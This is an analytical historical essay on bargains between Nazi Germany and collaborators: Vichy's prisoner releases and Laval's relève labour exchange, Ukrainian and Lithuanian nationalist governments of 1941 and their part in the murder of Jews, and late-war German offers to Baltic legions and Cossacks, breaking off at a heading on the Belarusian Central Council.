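Scapini was a member of parliament who had lost his sight in the First World War. The French Foreign Ministry's *Georges Scapini* (2012), a guide to his papers, records that Pétain put him in charge of prisoner questions on 31 July 1940 and soon gave him an ambassador's rank, equal to Abetz's. He kept the post until 1944. The Germans arrested him that December, according to the Hoover Institution's *Register of the Georges Scapini papers*.

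On 16 November 1940, Scapini signed a protocol in Berlin that made France the "protecting power" for its own prisoners. A protecting power is normally a neutral country that inspects the camps and takes up complaints with the captor. The United States had been doing this for France. The ministry's guide calls the protocol the first result of the policy announced at Montoire, and Scheck's *The Prisoner of War Question and the Beginnings of Collaboration* (2010) also places it at the start of collaboration.

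France gained direct access to the camps through Scapini's staff, who could also negotiate with the German high command about treatment and releases. The American embassy had too few people even for routine inspections. But France gave up an independent observer. Keitel said at Nuremberg, in testimony published by the Harvard Law School Library Nuremberg Trials Project, that Scapini had done the job personally and that "a protecting power in its proper shape did not exist" for the French.

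American protection of French prisoners would have ended anyway when the United States entered the war in December 1941, but Switzerland could have taken over, as it did for British prisoners. Instead, when Germany put French prisoners into arms factories, the Vichy government was responsible for objecting, and it constantly needed German favours.

### Early releases

From the autumn of 1940 Germany sent home prisoners whose occupations were short of workers in France, including doctors, nurses, postmen and gendarmes. In 1941, after Vichy lobbied for it, Germany extended the releases to First World War veterans and fathers of four or more children. Prisoners with good connections could also get Vichy to request their release by name, so a disproportionate number of those who came home early were from the upper classes.

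The Germans had kept most colonial soldiers in camps in France, partly to keep them away from German women. Scheck, in *French Colonial Soldiers in German Captivity during World War II*, treats the release of ten thousand North Africans as part of the same diplomacy. Germany released some men for its own reasons. When it freed Flemish Belgians, for example, it also freed some prisoners from the Flemish-speaking corner of France.

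These concessions were real, but Germany could take them back. Many of the men were officially only "on leave from captivity". In *The Unpublished Diary of Pierre Laval*, the defence he wrote in prison in 1945, Laval says they lived under constant threat of return to Germany. After General Henri Giraud escaped from the fortress of Königstein in April 1942, Hitler stopped the releases.

### The terms of the relève

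Germany had been recruiting French civilians since 1940, and Laval puts the number who had gone by May 1942 at around 150,000. By then few people were volunteering, which Spina (2017), in *Working in the Enemy's Country*, blames on letters home from earlier volunteers describing bad food, dirty camps and employers who ignored the contracts. By June 1942 about 45,000 volunteers, one in four, had broken their contracts. On 20 May Germany extended all temporary contracts indefinitely, so people who had signed up for a fixed period could no longer leave, and a month later it was asking for more volunteers.

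The request came from Fritz Sauckel, a Nazi party leader whom Hitler had put in charge of labour in March 1942. In his programme of 20 April (German History Intersections, *Fritz Sauckel's Labor Mobilization Program (April 20, 1942)*), he counted prisoners of war and recruited foreigners together as labour for the war economy. Laval said Sauckel told him in May that France had to supply 250,000 workers by the end of July and that, if too few volunteered, he would conscript them, starting with the prisoners on leave, and cut France's coal supplies.

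Laval proposed that Germany free one prisoner for every worker. Sauckel reminded him that Hitler had stopped the releases, but telephoned Hitler and returned the next day with an offer of 50,000 farm workers from the prison camps for 150,000 industrial workers. Sauckel refused an equal exchange because "these French prisoners are already working in Germany". Laval wrote this account while facing a capital charge, and he is the only source for details such as his fainting during the argument. Other sources confirm the offer.

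Sauckel's objection made sense from the German point of view, because an equal exchange would have left Germany with no more workers than before. At three to one, Germany would gain 100,000 workers and trade farmhands for the skilled men its arms factories needed.

Sources disagree about how many workers France was supposed to send for the 50,000 prisoners. The caption to the Musée de la Libération's propaganda poster *Affiche « La relève continue »* gives 250,000, while many other accounts give 150,000. The larger figure seems to include everyone Sauckel wanted, and the smaller one only the skilled workers. His next demand, in January 1943, was divided the same way, into 150,000 skilled and 100,000 unskilled workers. So the rate was three to one counting only the skilled workers, whose departure earned the releases, and five to one counting everyone. A German official's letter of August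 1942 mentions 350,000 workers, 150,000 of them skilled metalworkers.

Laval announced the scheme on the radio on 22 June 1942, in the speech in which he said he hoped for a German victory. He called it the relève, the French word for one shift relieving another. On 11 August he met the first trainload of returning prisoners at Compiègne. According to *War Workers for Germany*, a press report of the day in Papers Past, he told them that Hitler had agreed to release 50,000 men when the 150,000 specialists "are dispatched". If those were the exact terms, Germany did not have to release any prisoners until all the specialists had left, and it released the men at Compiègne early.

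### Who went and who came back

Spina finds that by the end of September only 17,000 skilled workers had agreed to go, along with 32,500 unskilled ones. *Recruitment and Conscription*, on the German educational site Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit, says that a third of the hoped-for 150,000 came forward, which is true only if the unskilled workers are included. Only skilled workers counted towards the release of prisoners, so at the agreed rate the 17,000 would have secured the release of about 5,700.

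Many of the prisoners who came back were old or sick, although Vichy's propaganda showed healthy peasants returning to their fields. Germany was often glad to release these men because they could not work, and it should already have released some of them under earlier agreements. In 1942 the American magazine Time described a train that brought 452 sick and wounded prisoners into Paris while six trainloads of healthy workers left for Germany. Time was hostile to Laval's government, and this train may have been an unusually bad case, but the description fits what historians later found.

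### From volunteers to conscripts

Germany had prepared to conscript workers before the relève began. According to the Nuremberg transcript published by Harvard Law School, the French prosecution read out a directive of 29 January 1942 that told officials in the occupied countries to draft rules for forced recruitment and keep them ready in case too few people volunteered.

On 26 August 1942 Elmar Michel, the head of economic affairs in the German military administration, wrote to Vichy that voluntary recruitment had failed. His letter, which appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, listed the decrees he wanted. Vichy's law of 4 September largely followed the letter. Nobody could change jobs without official approval, and men between 18 and 50 had to report to the town hall if they worked 30 hours a week or less. The government could send workers wherever it needed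 them, including to Germany.

Berger calls this the "forced relève". Prisoners still came home, but now in exchange for conscripts. Time's *France factories at work* reported that at least ten labour ministry officials resigned in protest. When workers at the Renault plant near Paris went on strike, the Germans threatened to shoot 50 hostages in the factory yard. Laval obtained fifteen more days, until 1 November, to deliver the first 150,000 men. The following February, Sauckel told Hitler that the first French programme had been completed by the end of December.

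By then Sauckel had demanded another 250,000 workers, to arrive by mid-March 1943. On 4 January Hitler had let it be known that German recruiters no longer needed to show the French any particular consideration. On 16 February Vichy created the Compulsory Labour Service (STO), which could call up all men born between 1920 and 1922.

Spina estimates that by the summer of 1943 compulsion had supplied 92 percent of the workers Germany demanded. *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*, a doctoral thesis, finds that no other occupied country met German demands so fully. It estimates that 600,000 to 650,000 French people had been forced to go to Germany by the summer of 1944. From mid-1943 many more men went into hiding, and some of them joined the Resistance.

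### Prisoners turned into civilian workers

Sauckel returned to Paris on 9 April 1943 with another offer. For every French worker who arrived in Germany, one prisoner could become a "free worker". The prisoner would sign a contract and no longer be guarded, but he would stay in Germany.

*Sold by Laval*, a wartime press report on Papers Past, quotes German officials in Paris as saying that this "again proves German good faith". It also wrongly claims that prisoners who refused would face a court martial. About 221,000 prisoners accepted. The great majority refused, according to the French prosecutors at Nuremberg.

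The prosecutors argued that the converted prisoners gained almost nothing. Their work, housing and rations stayed the same, and they lost their Red Cross parcels and the diplomatic protection they had as prisoners of war. Berger is less negative, noting that they earned much more while their families still received army allowances. For a few months, they could also hope for home leave. Of the first 1,000 men who went on leave in April, 43 failed to return. In August, 2,000 out of 8,000 stayed away, and the Germans then stopped the leave.

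Germany gained much more from the arrangement. It could use these men in arms factories without openly breaking the Geneva Convention, and it freed about 30,000 guards for other duties. It also gave Vichy a concession to announce without sending any of them home permanently.

### How many prisoners came home

If Germany took 1.6 million French prisoners and a million were still in Germany in 1945, about 600,000 had gone home or died by then. The table breaks down this group as far as the figures allow.

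| What happened to them | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Returned through the relève | 80,000 to 100,000 |
| Escaped | 70,000 |
| Died in captivity | 37,000 |
| Released in other ways, including veterans, fathers, men in needed occupations and the sick | 400,000 (what remains after subtracting the others) |
| Still in Germany in 1945, including most of the converted prisoners | 1,000,000 |

The 400,000 released prisoners are hard to divide between men Vichy bargained for and men Germany wanted to release anyway, because a man could qualify on several grounds, as a sick veteran with four children would. Some men released as sick were healthy. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, got home with forged papers that said he was disabled. Vichy's bargaining succeeded most clearly for veterans and fathers of large families. Releasing doctors and gendarmes helped both sides, since Germany also needed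 France to run smoothly. Germany probably needed little persuading to release the seriously ill.

The escapers had freed themselves, although Vichy may have helped them stay free. Laval claims that 80,000 of them were living in the southern zone when the Germans occupied it in November 1942, and that the Germans kept a promise not to arrest them.

Most of the prisoners who went home did so before the relève. Laval said at Compiègne in August 1942 that 1.2 million were still in Germany, so about 400,000 had already left or died. In his prison defence he claimed that about 600,000 men were on leave from captivity that spring, in addition to a million whom the Germans had freed in France in 1940. These numbers are impossible if Germany captured only 1.8 million men and still held 1.2 million. The 600,000 makes sense only as the total of all captured men who were not prisoners in Germany at the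 time, including those never taken there.

According to Berger, the number of French prisoners working in Germany fell from 1,192,000 in April 1941 to 946,000 in July 1942 and 730,000 in the autumn of 1943. The two drops were about the same size, but much of the second came from converting prisoners into civilian workers, who were still working in Germany.

### Whether Germany kept the agreement

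Germany released more or less the number of prisoners it owed. The first 150,000 skilled workers entitled France to 50,000 prisoners. If the same rate applied to Sauckel's second demand, France was due 100,000 in all, which matches the higher estimate of how many returned. If the lower estimate is right, Germany fell short by about a fifth.

Germany did much worse in its choice of prisoners. Sauckel had offered farm workers, but Germany sent many men who were too old or ill to work, and counted toward the exchange some whom it was already obliged to release. This was dishonest, but harder to call a breach of contract, because Laval describes an oral offer that Hitler approved by telephone and mentions no condition about age or health.

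The relève was a bad deal for France even on its agreed terms, and it got worse. The German federal archives (Bundesarchiv) count at least 390,000 French civilians who went to Germany by 1943 under what they call the "actual and apparent" exchange. That is about four or five workers for every prisoner who came home.

Laval said he had accepted the exchange to stop the Germans from drafting French workers. Sauckel had never promised not to draft them, and had threatened to do so from the beginning. Vichy passed its first forced labour law less than eleven weeks after Laval announced the relève.

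## Ukrainian, Baltic and Belarusian nationalists, 1941 to 1943: governments proclaimed and dissolved

Unlike Laval, who could bargain as the head of a government that Germany recognised, the nationalists of the western Soviet Union had no government, and most lived in exile or under Soviet police surveillance. The Soviet Union had taken eastern Poland, with its large Ukrainian and Belarusian populations, in September 1939, and it annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in the summer of 1940. Deportations and executions followed, and by 1941 many people there hoped for a German attack. Germany attacked on 22 June, and within days nationalists in Kaunas and Lviv proclaimed governments and waited to see whether Germany would accept them.

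### Why they expected independence

Veterans of the failed war for Ukrainian independence were prominent among the founders of the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) in 1929. Stepan Bandera's faction, the OUN-B, claimed in a memorandum to the Germans that the movement had worked with Germany from the start because it expected Germany to sponsor a united Ukrainian state (translated by the blog Neodemocracy, 2022).

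Rudling (2011) argues in *The OUN, the UPA and the Holocaust* that Slovak independence in 1939 suggested Hitler was willing to break up multi-ethnic states and set up fascist ones in their place. When Croatia followed in April 1941, the OUN-B leaders in Kraków sent Pavelić a telegram of congratulation. Carpatho-Ukraine, the eastern tip of Czechoslovakia, was a less encouraging precedent. It declared independence a day after Slovakia, but Hitler refused to recognise it and let Hungary take it, and its government fled within hours. In its memorandum, the OUN-B mentioned this episode and said it had kept to its pro-German policy anyway.

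The OUN-B also had contacts in the German army. Early in 1941 it sent Riko Yary, who had long been close to German intelligence, to negotiate with three reserve officers, including Hans Koch, a professor who worked for the Abwehr. By April the Germans had agreed to train about 700 Ukrainians in two battalions, Nachtigall and Roland. In *The Third Reich and Ukraine* (1993), a history sympathetic to the OUN-B but full of German documents, Kosyk explains that the faction wanted the core of a national army and the Wehrmacht's protection from the Gestapo, since Germany had banned political activity by émigrés.

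Under the terms described in Myroslav Yurkevich's chapter of *Ukraine during World War II* (Boshyk 1986), the OUN-B would have political control of the units, and they would fight only Soviet forces. When the Germans wanted Nachtigall to swear loyalty to Hitler, its senior Ukrainian, Roman Shukhevych, protested, and the men swore allegiance to Ukraine and the OUN-B leadership instead.

These concessions were substantial, but they concerned soldiers, not statehood. Rudling thinks the OUN-B also took encouragement from people in the Abwehr and around Alfred Rosenberg, who talked of replacing the Soviet Union with a smaller Russia and a ring of buffer states. None of them could commit Germany to this. On 14 April 1941 the OUN-M, the rival faction under Andrii Melnyk, asked Berlin for official guarantees about Ukraine's future and received none. The OUN-B acknowledged that summer that German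 officials had told it before the invasion they had no authority to discuss the question. Germany therefore broke no promise of independence to either faction, though it willingly used men who were hoping for one.

It is less clear how much independence the OUN-B would have settled for. Rudling believes it wanted a status like Slovakia's or Croatia's. But in the memorandum it delivered to Hitler's chancellery on 23 June, the OUN-B rejected both as models and demanded a Ukrainian army and an economy not run from Berlin. It also warned that Ukrainians who welcomed the Germans as liberators would soon change their minds if Germany did not restore their state. These demands may have been an opening bid. In March 1944 an OUN-B negotiator told the SS that Ukraine would have been satisfied with a protectorate in 1941. But he was seeking German help, and had good reason to make the old demands sound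 modest.

### The Lviv proclamation

In May 1941 the OUN-B instructed its members to proclaim a state as soon as the Soviet army had gone, without waiting for German permission. Between 5,000 and 8,000 of them followed the German army in small groups, many with false papers, to take over town halls and organise militias. Soviet troops left Lviv on 29 June, and Nachtigall marched in with German troops the next morning.

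That evening Yaroslav Stetsko, Bandera's 29-year-old deputy, gathered an assembly in the building of the Ukrainian educational society Prosvita. He proclaimed the restoration of the Ukrainian state in Bandera's name and became its prime minister. Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Proclamation of Ukrainian statehood, 1941* describes this as a plan to force Germany to commit itself. If Germany refused, the proclamation could still serve as a rallying point for resistance.

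Rudling quotes a pledge in the proclamation that the new state would "cooperate closely with National Socialist Greater Germany" under Hitler's leadership, but the version Kosyk prints does not contain it. We can learn little about the OUN-B's policy at the time from this difference, because on 3 July Stetsko also wrote to Hitler, Mussolini, Franco and Pavelić to present his state as a loyal member of the new fascist Europe. The letter to Hitler reached the chancellery two weeks later, and officials there did not pass it on.

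Hans Koch and another Abwehr officer arrived during the meeting, and a radio announcer took their presence for German approval. Both men later told a German inquiry that they had approved nothing. Koch said he had reminded the assembly that only Hitler could give orders in Ukraine. The two officers were protecting themselves, but Bandera never contradicted them.

On 3 July Ernst Kundt, an under-secretary in the General Government (the German-run part of Poland), questioned Bandera in Kraków. Kundt told him and several other Ukrainian politicians that Germany had no Ukrainian allies and had conquered the territory for itself. When Kundt asked whether he had ordered the proclamation, Bandera said he had given the order before the war began. He added that he had not relied on any German consent, "but only on the mandate that I have received from the Ukrainian people".

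The Germans arrested Bandera on 5 July and Stetsko on 9 July, and took both to Berlin. They held off cracking down on the whole movement because, according to a security police report of 4 July, they hoped for a Ukrainian uprising behind the Soviet lines west of Kyiv and did not want to spoil it.

In Berlin, Colonel Erwin Stoltze of the Abwehr told Stetsko that his proclamation would cost German lives, because Russian soldiers would now fight to keep their empire together. Stetsko replied that Germany already had the Russians against it and would now have the Ukrainians against it too. The Germans kept the two leaders under house arrest and pressed them for weeks to withdraw the proclamation, but both refused. The OUN-B argued that only an elected national assembly could dissolve the government. On 14 August, Stetsko took sole responsibility for the affair.

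The Center for Urban History's *OUN* associates the end of hopes for German support with 30 June. That is a little early, because the OUN-B was still offering Berlin an alliance in August.

### The division of Ukraine and the shootings

At a conference on 16 July, Hitler told his closest colleagues that Germany would never leave the conquered east. The next day he assigned Galicia, the region around Lviv, to the General Government, with effect from 1 August. This cut the OUN-B's home region off from the rest of Ukraine, which some German officials thought would keep Galician nationalism from spreading east. Many Ukrainians saw it as a return to Poland. Stetsko protested from house arrest, and OUN-B activists in Germany collected 1,224 signatures on a petition that also asked for the release of both leaders, but Berlin ignored it.

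Romania received northern Bukovina and a strip of southern Ukraine that included Odessa. A decree of 20 August put the occupied territory farther east under a Reichskommissariat Ukraine, which grew as the army handed over more land. Hitler appointed Erich Koch, the Nazi party leader of East Prussia, to run it. Koch governed from the provincial town of Rivne rather than from Kyiv.

By then the Germans were dissolving the OUN-B's militias and replacing them with their own police force. In mid-September they arrested OUN-B members across Ukraine and Germany, and moved Bandera from house arrest to prison. On 25 November a unit of the German security police ordered its outposts to arrest all the movement's functionaries, on the grounds that they were planning an uprising. The police were to interrogate them, then kill them secretly "as looters". UCRDC's *Between Hitler and Stalin* notes that the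 Germans executed many of the activists they arrested from September onwards. Bandera and Stetsko, whom the Germans might still find useful, spent much of the war in comparative comfort in a special block at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

Fearing a mutiny, the Germans also withdrew Nachtigall and Roland from the front and merged them into a police battalion. In 1942 they sent it to Belarus to fight Soviet partisans. When its contract ran out at the end of the year, the men refused to renew it. They complained that the Germans had not given them equal rights with German soldiers or supported their families as promised. The Germans arrested the officers, but Shukhevych escaped and soon became commander of the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), the OUN-B's partisan force. Rudling calls the OUN-B's break with Germany half-hearted because many of its members kept serving in German uniform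 until 1943.

### The Melnyk faction

The OUN-M thought the Lviv proclamation premature and tried to earn German goodwill through loyalty. On 6 July Melnyk and several other veterans of the war of 1918 to 1921 asked Hitler for the honour of joining the "crusade against Bolshevik barbarity". They did not mention independence, and Hitler did not answer. A few days later the OUN-M and the other Ukrainian groups in Lviv, except the OUN-B, assured Hans Koch of their loyalty.

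Melnyk's caution brought his followers some rewards for about three months. After the Germans took Kyiv in September, OUN-M members helped run the city's administration, published a newspaper and set up a Ukrainian National Council. According to Yurkevich, they meant to proclaim independence there, but the Germans hunted them down before they could. The Germans banned the council in November, arrested the newspaper's editors in December and shot a number of OUN-M members early in 1942, including the poet Olena Teliha. They kept Melnyk under house arrest and sent him to Sachsenhausen in 1944.

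The two factions had also become enemies. On 30 August 1941 an assassin killed two OUN-M leaders, Omelian Senyk and Mykola Stsiborsky, in Zhytomyr. Kosyk blames a Soviet agent, while Rudling thinks the OUN-B was very probably responsible. The Germans used the murders as a reason to arrest OUN-B members.

### Lithuania's Provisional Government

Lithuanian nationalists had a stronger claim than the Ukrainians. Their country had been independent until June 1940, and some of its envoys were still at their posts abroad. *Lithuanian Political Illusions* (Kasparavičius, 2017) finds that the plan to restore the state with German help began to take shape in the first days of the Soviet occupation. Kazys Škirpa, the former envoy in Berlin, founded the Lithuanian Activist Front (LAF) there in November 1940. LAF members secretly formed a government on 22 April 1941, according to EHRI's *Laikinoji Lietuvos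 Vyriausybė*.

On 23 June, the second day of the invasion, insurgents in Kaunas seized the radio station and announced a Lithuanian government. They held much of the city when German troops arrived. The Germans detained Škirpa, the intended prime minister, in Berlin, so Juozas Ambrazevičius, a literary scholar, took his place. Stasys Lozoraitis, the head of Lithuania's diplomats in exile, shared the ministers' hopes. Kasparavičius notes that he sent a telegram from Rome congratulating Italy's foreign minister on the invasion.

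The Germans were less harsh in Lithuania than in Lviv, and avoided recognising the government. A memorandum that reached Hitler on 5 July, which Kosyk cites, complained that German planners had wanted only an advisory office in Lithuania, while the army was working with the new ministers and relying on their partisans. The ministers kept meeting and issuing laws, but the Germans would not let them publish the laws in the press or announce them on the radio. At the end of July a German civil administration took over under Adrian von Renteln. On 5 August he told the ministers that their work was over and invited them to stay on as his advisers. Most declined, and the government recorded that it was suspending its activities against its will. The Germans banned the Lithuanian Activist Front (LAF) in September.

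### Reichskommissariat Ostland

Hitler put Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and much of Belarus into a single Reichskommissariat, Ostland, under Hinrich Lohse in Riga. Each country had a German general commissioner. Under him, a local administration could run schools, farms and village government but could not decide policy.

In Latvia the Germans rejected several groups that tried to form a government in July 1941, and later appointed a retired general, Oskars Dankers, to head a board of directors. In Estonia Jüri Uluots, the last prime minister before the Soviet takeover, asked the Germans to allow an independent government. They instead chose Hjalmar Mäe to head the local administration. He was a right-wing politician who had spent the previous months in Germany and had no comparable claim to represent the country.

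Belarusian nationalists had a much smaller following and received less. In October 1941 the general commissioner in Minsk, Wilhelm Kube, let Ivan Yermachenka, an émigré from Prague, set up a welfare organisation called the Belarusian People's Self-Help. Kube also permitted Belarusian-language schools and newspapers. Yermachenka hoped to turn the organisation into a government, but Kube dismissed him in 1943. From that year the Germans formed larger national legions and committees in the east.

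### The murder of the Jews

The Germans relied on local helpers most heavily for policing and for killing Jews. On 17 June 1941 Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, told his officers to encourage local people to begin the violence, and many were already willing. On 25 June Stetsko wrote to Bandera that the OUN-B was forming a militia "that will help remove the Jews". The retreating Soviet secret police had murdered thousands of prisoners in the jails of western Ukraine, and the Germans and their supporters blamed the Jews for these killings.

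Pogroms in Lviv killed about 4,000 Jews between 30 June and 3 July, while Stetsko was forming his cabinet. Rudling cites at least 58 pogroms across western Ukraine, with estimates of 13,000 to 35,000 dead. He documents that OUN militiamen took part, and also holds that Nachtigall soldiers shot Jews near Vinnytsia in July. EHRI's *Iaroslav Stetsko Informs the Germans of his support* presents a statement for the Germans from that month in which Stetsko endorsed their "methods of exterminating Jewry".

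The Lithuanian ministers' responsibility is more disputed. Suziedelis (2025), in *The Burden of 1941*, counts their conduct in the first week of the war among the most contentious questions in the history of the occupation. Kasparavičius quotes their resolution of 25 June to extend partisan operations in the countryside, where "gangs of Bolsheviks, Communists and Jews" remained. The next day, while Lithuanians and Germans were murdering Jews in the streets of Kaunas, the ministers asked the German commandant to intensify the "cleansing operation" and to give their partisans more freedom.

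The German security police directed the genocide, and the ministers did not plan it. But the ministers had authorised a Lithuanian battalion, and some of its men were soon shooting Jews at a fort outside Kaunas and then across the provinces. JewishGen's *LAF documents from Levinson's book* records that the restored local police also took part. On 1 December Karl Jäger, the security police commander in Kaunas, reported that his unit and its Lithuanian helpers had killed more than 130,000 people, nearly all of them Jews.

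In Latvia a commando under Viktors Arājs, a former policeman, murdered about 26,000 people, most of them Jews. Estonian police and militiamen killed most of the roughly 1,000 Jews who had not managed to flee. In Ukraine and Belarus the auxiliary police guarded ghettos, drove people to the pits, sealed off the killing sites and sometimes shot the victims themselves. The Germans paid these men wages and let them loot. Stetsko's militia and the Lithuanian battalions did not bring their leaders any closer to recognition.

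### Offices and property

Thousands of nationalists became mayors, village elders, police officers and school inspectors. The Germans needed them but could dismiss them at any time. Ukrainians had the most freedom in the General Government, where the governor-general, Hans Frank, wanted to play them off against the Poles. In 1940 he had recognised a Ukrainian Central Committee under the geographer Volodymyr Kubiiovych, and it extended its work to Galicia in 1941. The committee ran soup kitchens and student hostels, printed schoolbooks, and helped free about 85,000 Ukrainians whom Germany had captured in Polish uniform. Its statute limited it to welfare. The Germans never treated Kubiiovych as the head of a government, but he achieved more for ordinary Ukrainians than Bandera or Melnyk did.

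Many people had expected to recover the farms, shops and houses that the Soviets had nationalised. Lithuania's Provisional Government promised to return them, except to Jews, whose nationalised property it declared to belong to the Lithuanian state. The Germans took most of the nationalised property, claiming whatever the Soviet state had owned as booty. From late 1941 they returned some small shops and workshops in the Baltic countries. In February 1943 Rosenberg issued a decree restoring private property there, but officials carried it out slowly and incompletely.

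In Ukraine the Germans kept the collective farms because these made it easier to seize grain. On 2 July 1941 Heydrich had told his senior SS and police commanders that abolishing collective farming was out of the question for economic reasons.

### Was Rosenberg's plan a real alternative?

Of the Germans with some say over the east, Rosenberg came closest to offering the nationalists what they wanted. A memorandum of 2 April 1941 in his files divided the Soviet Union into seven regions. Ukraine would develop a national life "until the eventual establishment of statehood", either alone or in a federation with the Don region and the Caucasus. It was to hold Moscow in check and supply Germany with food and raw materials. For the Baltic peoples, by contrast, Rosenberg's instructions of May 1941 envisaged a German protectorate, Ostland, which would be settled with Germans and eventually absorbed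 into the Reich. Lithuanian, Latvian and Estonian nationalists would therefore have gained nothing if he had prevailed over his rivals.

Those rivals wanted food above all. On 2 May 1941 senior officials in Berlin agreed that the whole German army would have to be fed from Soviet territory in the third year of the war. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* shows that historians still disagree about how far this plan shaped the orders for the invasion. Rosenberg, or someone on his staff, objected to a purely economic administration, in a memorandum that prosecutors later read to the International Military Tribunal. Rosenberg became minister for the occupied east, but Erich Koch, his subordinate in Ukraine, held quite different views.

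Koch had direct access to Hitler and ignored Rosenberg. In August 1942 he came straight from Hitler's headquarters to tell a meeting of officials that there was no free Ukraine, and that their job was to make Ukrainians work for Germany. Hitler wanted three million tonnes of grain, and Koch said that feeding Ukrainian civilians did not matter by comparison.

Rosenberg had complained to Hitler that March about officials who called Ukrainians a colonial people to be handled with the whip. He accepted that Germany's aims were to exploit Ukraine's resources and settle Germans in parts of it, but objected that saying so openly made people less willing to work and drove them to join the partisans. He now wanted small concessions and a more tactful tone, and no longer proposed a Ukrainian state.

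Historians disagree about the original plan. Hai-Nyzhnyk, in *The Ukrainian State*, treats it as a project to restore Ukrainian statehood. Alexander Dallin's *German Rule in Russia* (1957) presents it as a distinct conception of the east that lost out to those of Koch, Göring and Himmler. Kosyk points out that none of the proposed national units would have been independent, and that Rosenberg followed Hitler's line once in office. Alex J. Kay, in *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder* (2006), argues that Rosenberg knew of and accepted the plans to starve much of the Soviet population.

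Kosyk and Kay make the stronger case. Rosenberg never had Hitler's consent to a Ukrainian state, and he gave way whenever Hitler overruled him. He was not a moderate in other respects either. In *Memorandum from Rosenberg file, 7 May 1941*, Rosenberg (1941) planned ghettos and forced labour for Ukraine's Jews before the invasion began. Yad Vashem's *Alfred Rosenberg and the Final Solution* describes how readily he agreed that November to let Himmler take charge of killing them. Rosenberg wanted a dependent Ukraine that would have to give Germany its grain, and the OUN-B had already told Berlin that even independence like Slovakia's was not enough.

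## German offers in the East once the war was being lost, 1943 to 1945

After Stalingrad, Germany needed soldiers from the peoples whose hopes of independence it had rejected in 1941, and German officials began to argue about what to offer them.

### The Baltic legions and the refusal of autonomy

The Germans announced an Estonian SS legion in August 1942. On 10 February 1943, a week after the last surrender at Stalingrad, Hitler ordered a Latvian one. The Center for Baltic Heritage has put online an account of Latvia in 1943, based on information that reached Sweden. It describes the order as an announcement that Latvia too was "allowed" to raise a legion of volunteers, with Latvian officers in command and all types of weapons. Rosenberg's decree on Baltic property also came in February, presumably to help recruiting. According to the same account, Latvians talked mostly about the mobilisation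 and the property decree, and cared more about the mobilisation.

Latvian officials had asked for much more. Late in 1942 Alfreds Valdmanis, who ran the justice department in the local administration, proposed that Latvia raise an army of 100,000 men in return for independence on the Slovak model. Rosenberg's ministry drafted schemes for Baltic autonomy, and by the end of 1943 some SS leaders favoured autonomy for Estonia and Latvia because they wanted the recruits. Hitler refused every time. In September 1943 he promised the Norwegians independence after the war, but he would not promise even that to the Latvians, whose country he meant to annex.

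The Latvian legion grew into two divisions, both under German commanders. Latvians led the regiments, and a Latvian general, Rūdolfs Bangerskis, became inspector-general with little authority. Most of the men were conscripts, but the Germans kept calling them volunteers because an occupier could not lawfully conscript the inhabitants. In February 1944, with the Red Army at the Estonian border, Jüri Uluots, whom the Germans had passed over in 1941, urged Estonians to obey a German call-up, and tens of thousands did. Uluots was trying to keep the Soviets out until Estonia could restore its own government, but Germany gave him no political concession in return.

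Lithuanians bargained harder. The SS tried to recruit a legion in Lithuania in 1943, but almost nobody joined. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Lithuanian SS Recruits*, an article on a military history blog, the Germans replaced the SS officer in charge and threatened to put all able-bodied men into labour camps. The Lithuanians held out for a force under their own officers, outside SS control, that would serve only inside Lithuania. In February 1944 the Germans accepted all these conditions. General Povilas Plechavičius appealed for volunteers, and within weeks more men had volunteered than the Germans had agreed to.

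This was a real concession, made while Germany still held the whole country, but it lasted three months. The Germans began demanding Lithuanians for service elsewhere, and in May they tried to put the units under the SS. Plechavičius refused and told his men to go home. The Germans arrested him and his staff, shot some of his soldiers and sent others to German air force units. The Germans seem to have accepted the terms mainly to get the men to enlist.

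### The declaration to the Cossacks, November 1943

The Cossacks came from frontier communities in southern Russia and Ukraine and had a long military tradition. Many had fought the Bolsheviks in the civil war and suffered heavily for it. Hitler accepted a theory that they descended from the Goths and so were not Slavs, and in April 1942 he allowed the army to arm them. Rosenberg did not count them as a nation.

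On 10 November 1943 Rosenberg and Keitel issued a declaration to them. The German text, *Kosaken!* (1943), has four promises:

1. All the rights and privileges of service that their forefathers had enjoyed.
2. Their autonomy.
3. The inviolability of the land they and their ancestors had acquired by their work.
4. If the war made it impossible for the time being to go home, land in eastern Europe "under the Führer's protection", with everything they needed for an independent life.

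The German army had left its last foothold in the Kuban, one of the main Cossack regions, a month earlier. The first three promises therefore concerned land that Germany would have had to reconquer, and it could carry out only the fourth. *I cosacchi e il Terzo Reich* (Ratushnyak and Verardo, 2016), which compares Russian and Italian sources, attributes the timing of the declaration to increasing desertions and to Germany's wish to use the Cossacks outside the Soviet Union. Germany had just sent a Cossack division to Yugoslavia to fight partisans, which was not what the men had enlisted for. The historian Alexander Dallin, whom the study quotes, called the declaration unique in German eastern policy and a sign of changed tactics.

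In March 1944 the Germans set up a central administration for the Cossacks under Pyotr Krasnov, an elderly émigré general. It had a bank and a military court but little power. By then thousands of Cossack soldiers and their families had been retreating with the German army for a year. They settled for some months in Ukraine and then in Belarus, where they ran their own villages and fought the local partisans. When the Red Army broke through in June, they moved to Poland. Their German liaison officer counted about 40,000 people, 17,000 of them soldiers, with 9,000 horses and some twenty camels.

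In July Rosenberg's ministry and the SS agreed to settle the Cossacks in Carnia, a mountainous district of Friuli in north-eastern Italy. They had first considered Carinthia, in southern Austria, but the Austrians protested. Germany had controlled Carnia since Italy's surrender and did not consult Mussolini's government. The Germans called the area *Kosakenland in Nord Italien*, and by September about fifty trains had arrived. Estimates of how many Cossacks eventually lived there range from 20,000 to 40,000.

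Carnia was in Italy, not eastern Europe, and partisans had set up their own republic in much of it, so the Cossacks had to help conquer the land they had been given. On 17 September, Krasnov ordered them to clear the partisans from the "temporary Cossack land" so that their families could settle there. Odilo Globocnik, the SS commander in the region, planned to expel the inhabitants of villages he considered unreliable and give their houses to Cossacks.

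Ratushnyak and Verardo think it very unlikely that Carnia was to be a new homeland for the Cossacks, though many histories describe it as one. They reason that Germany wanted to annex the area itself and would hardly have founded a Cossack state on its own border. Still, the Cossacks received land, houses and a good deal of self-government, more than anyone else in this section got, and kept them for about eight months. In May 1945 they crossed the Alps into Austria, and British troops handed most of them over to the Soviet Union.

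### The Belarusian Central Council, December 1943

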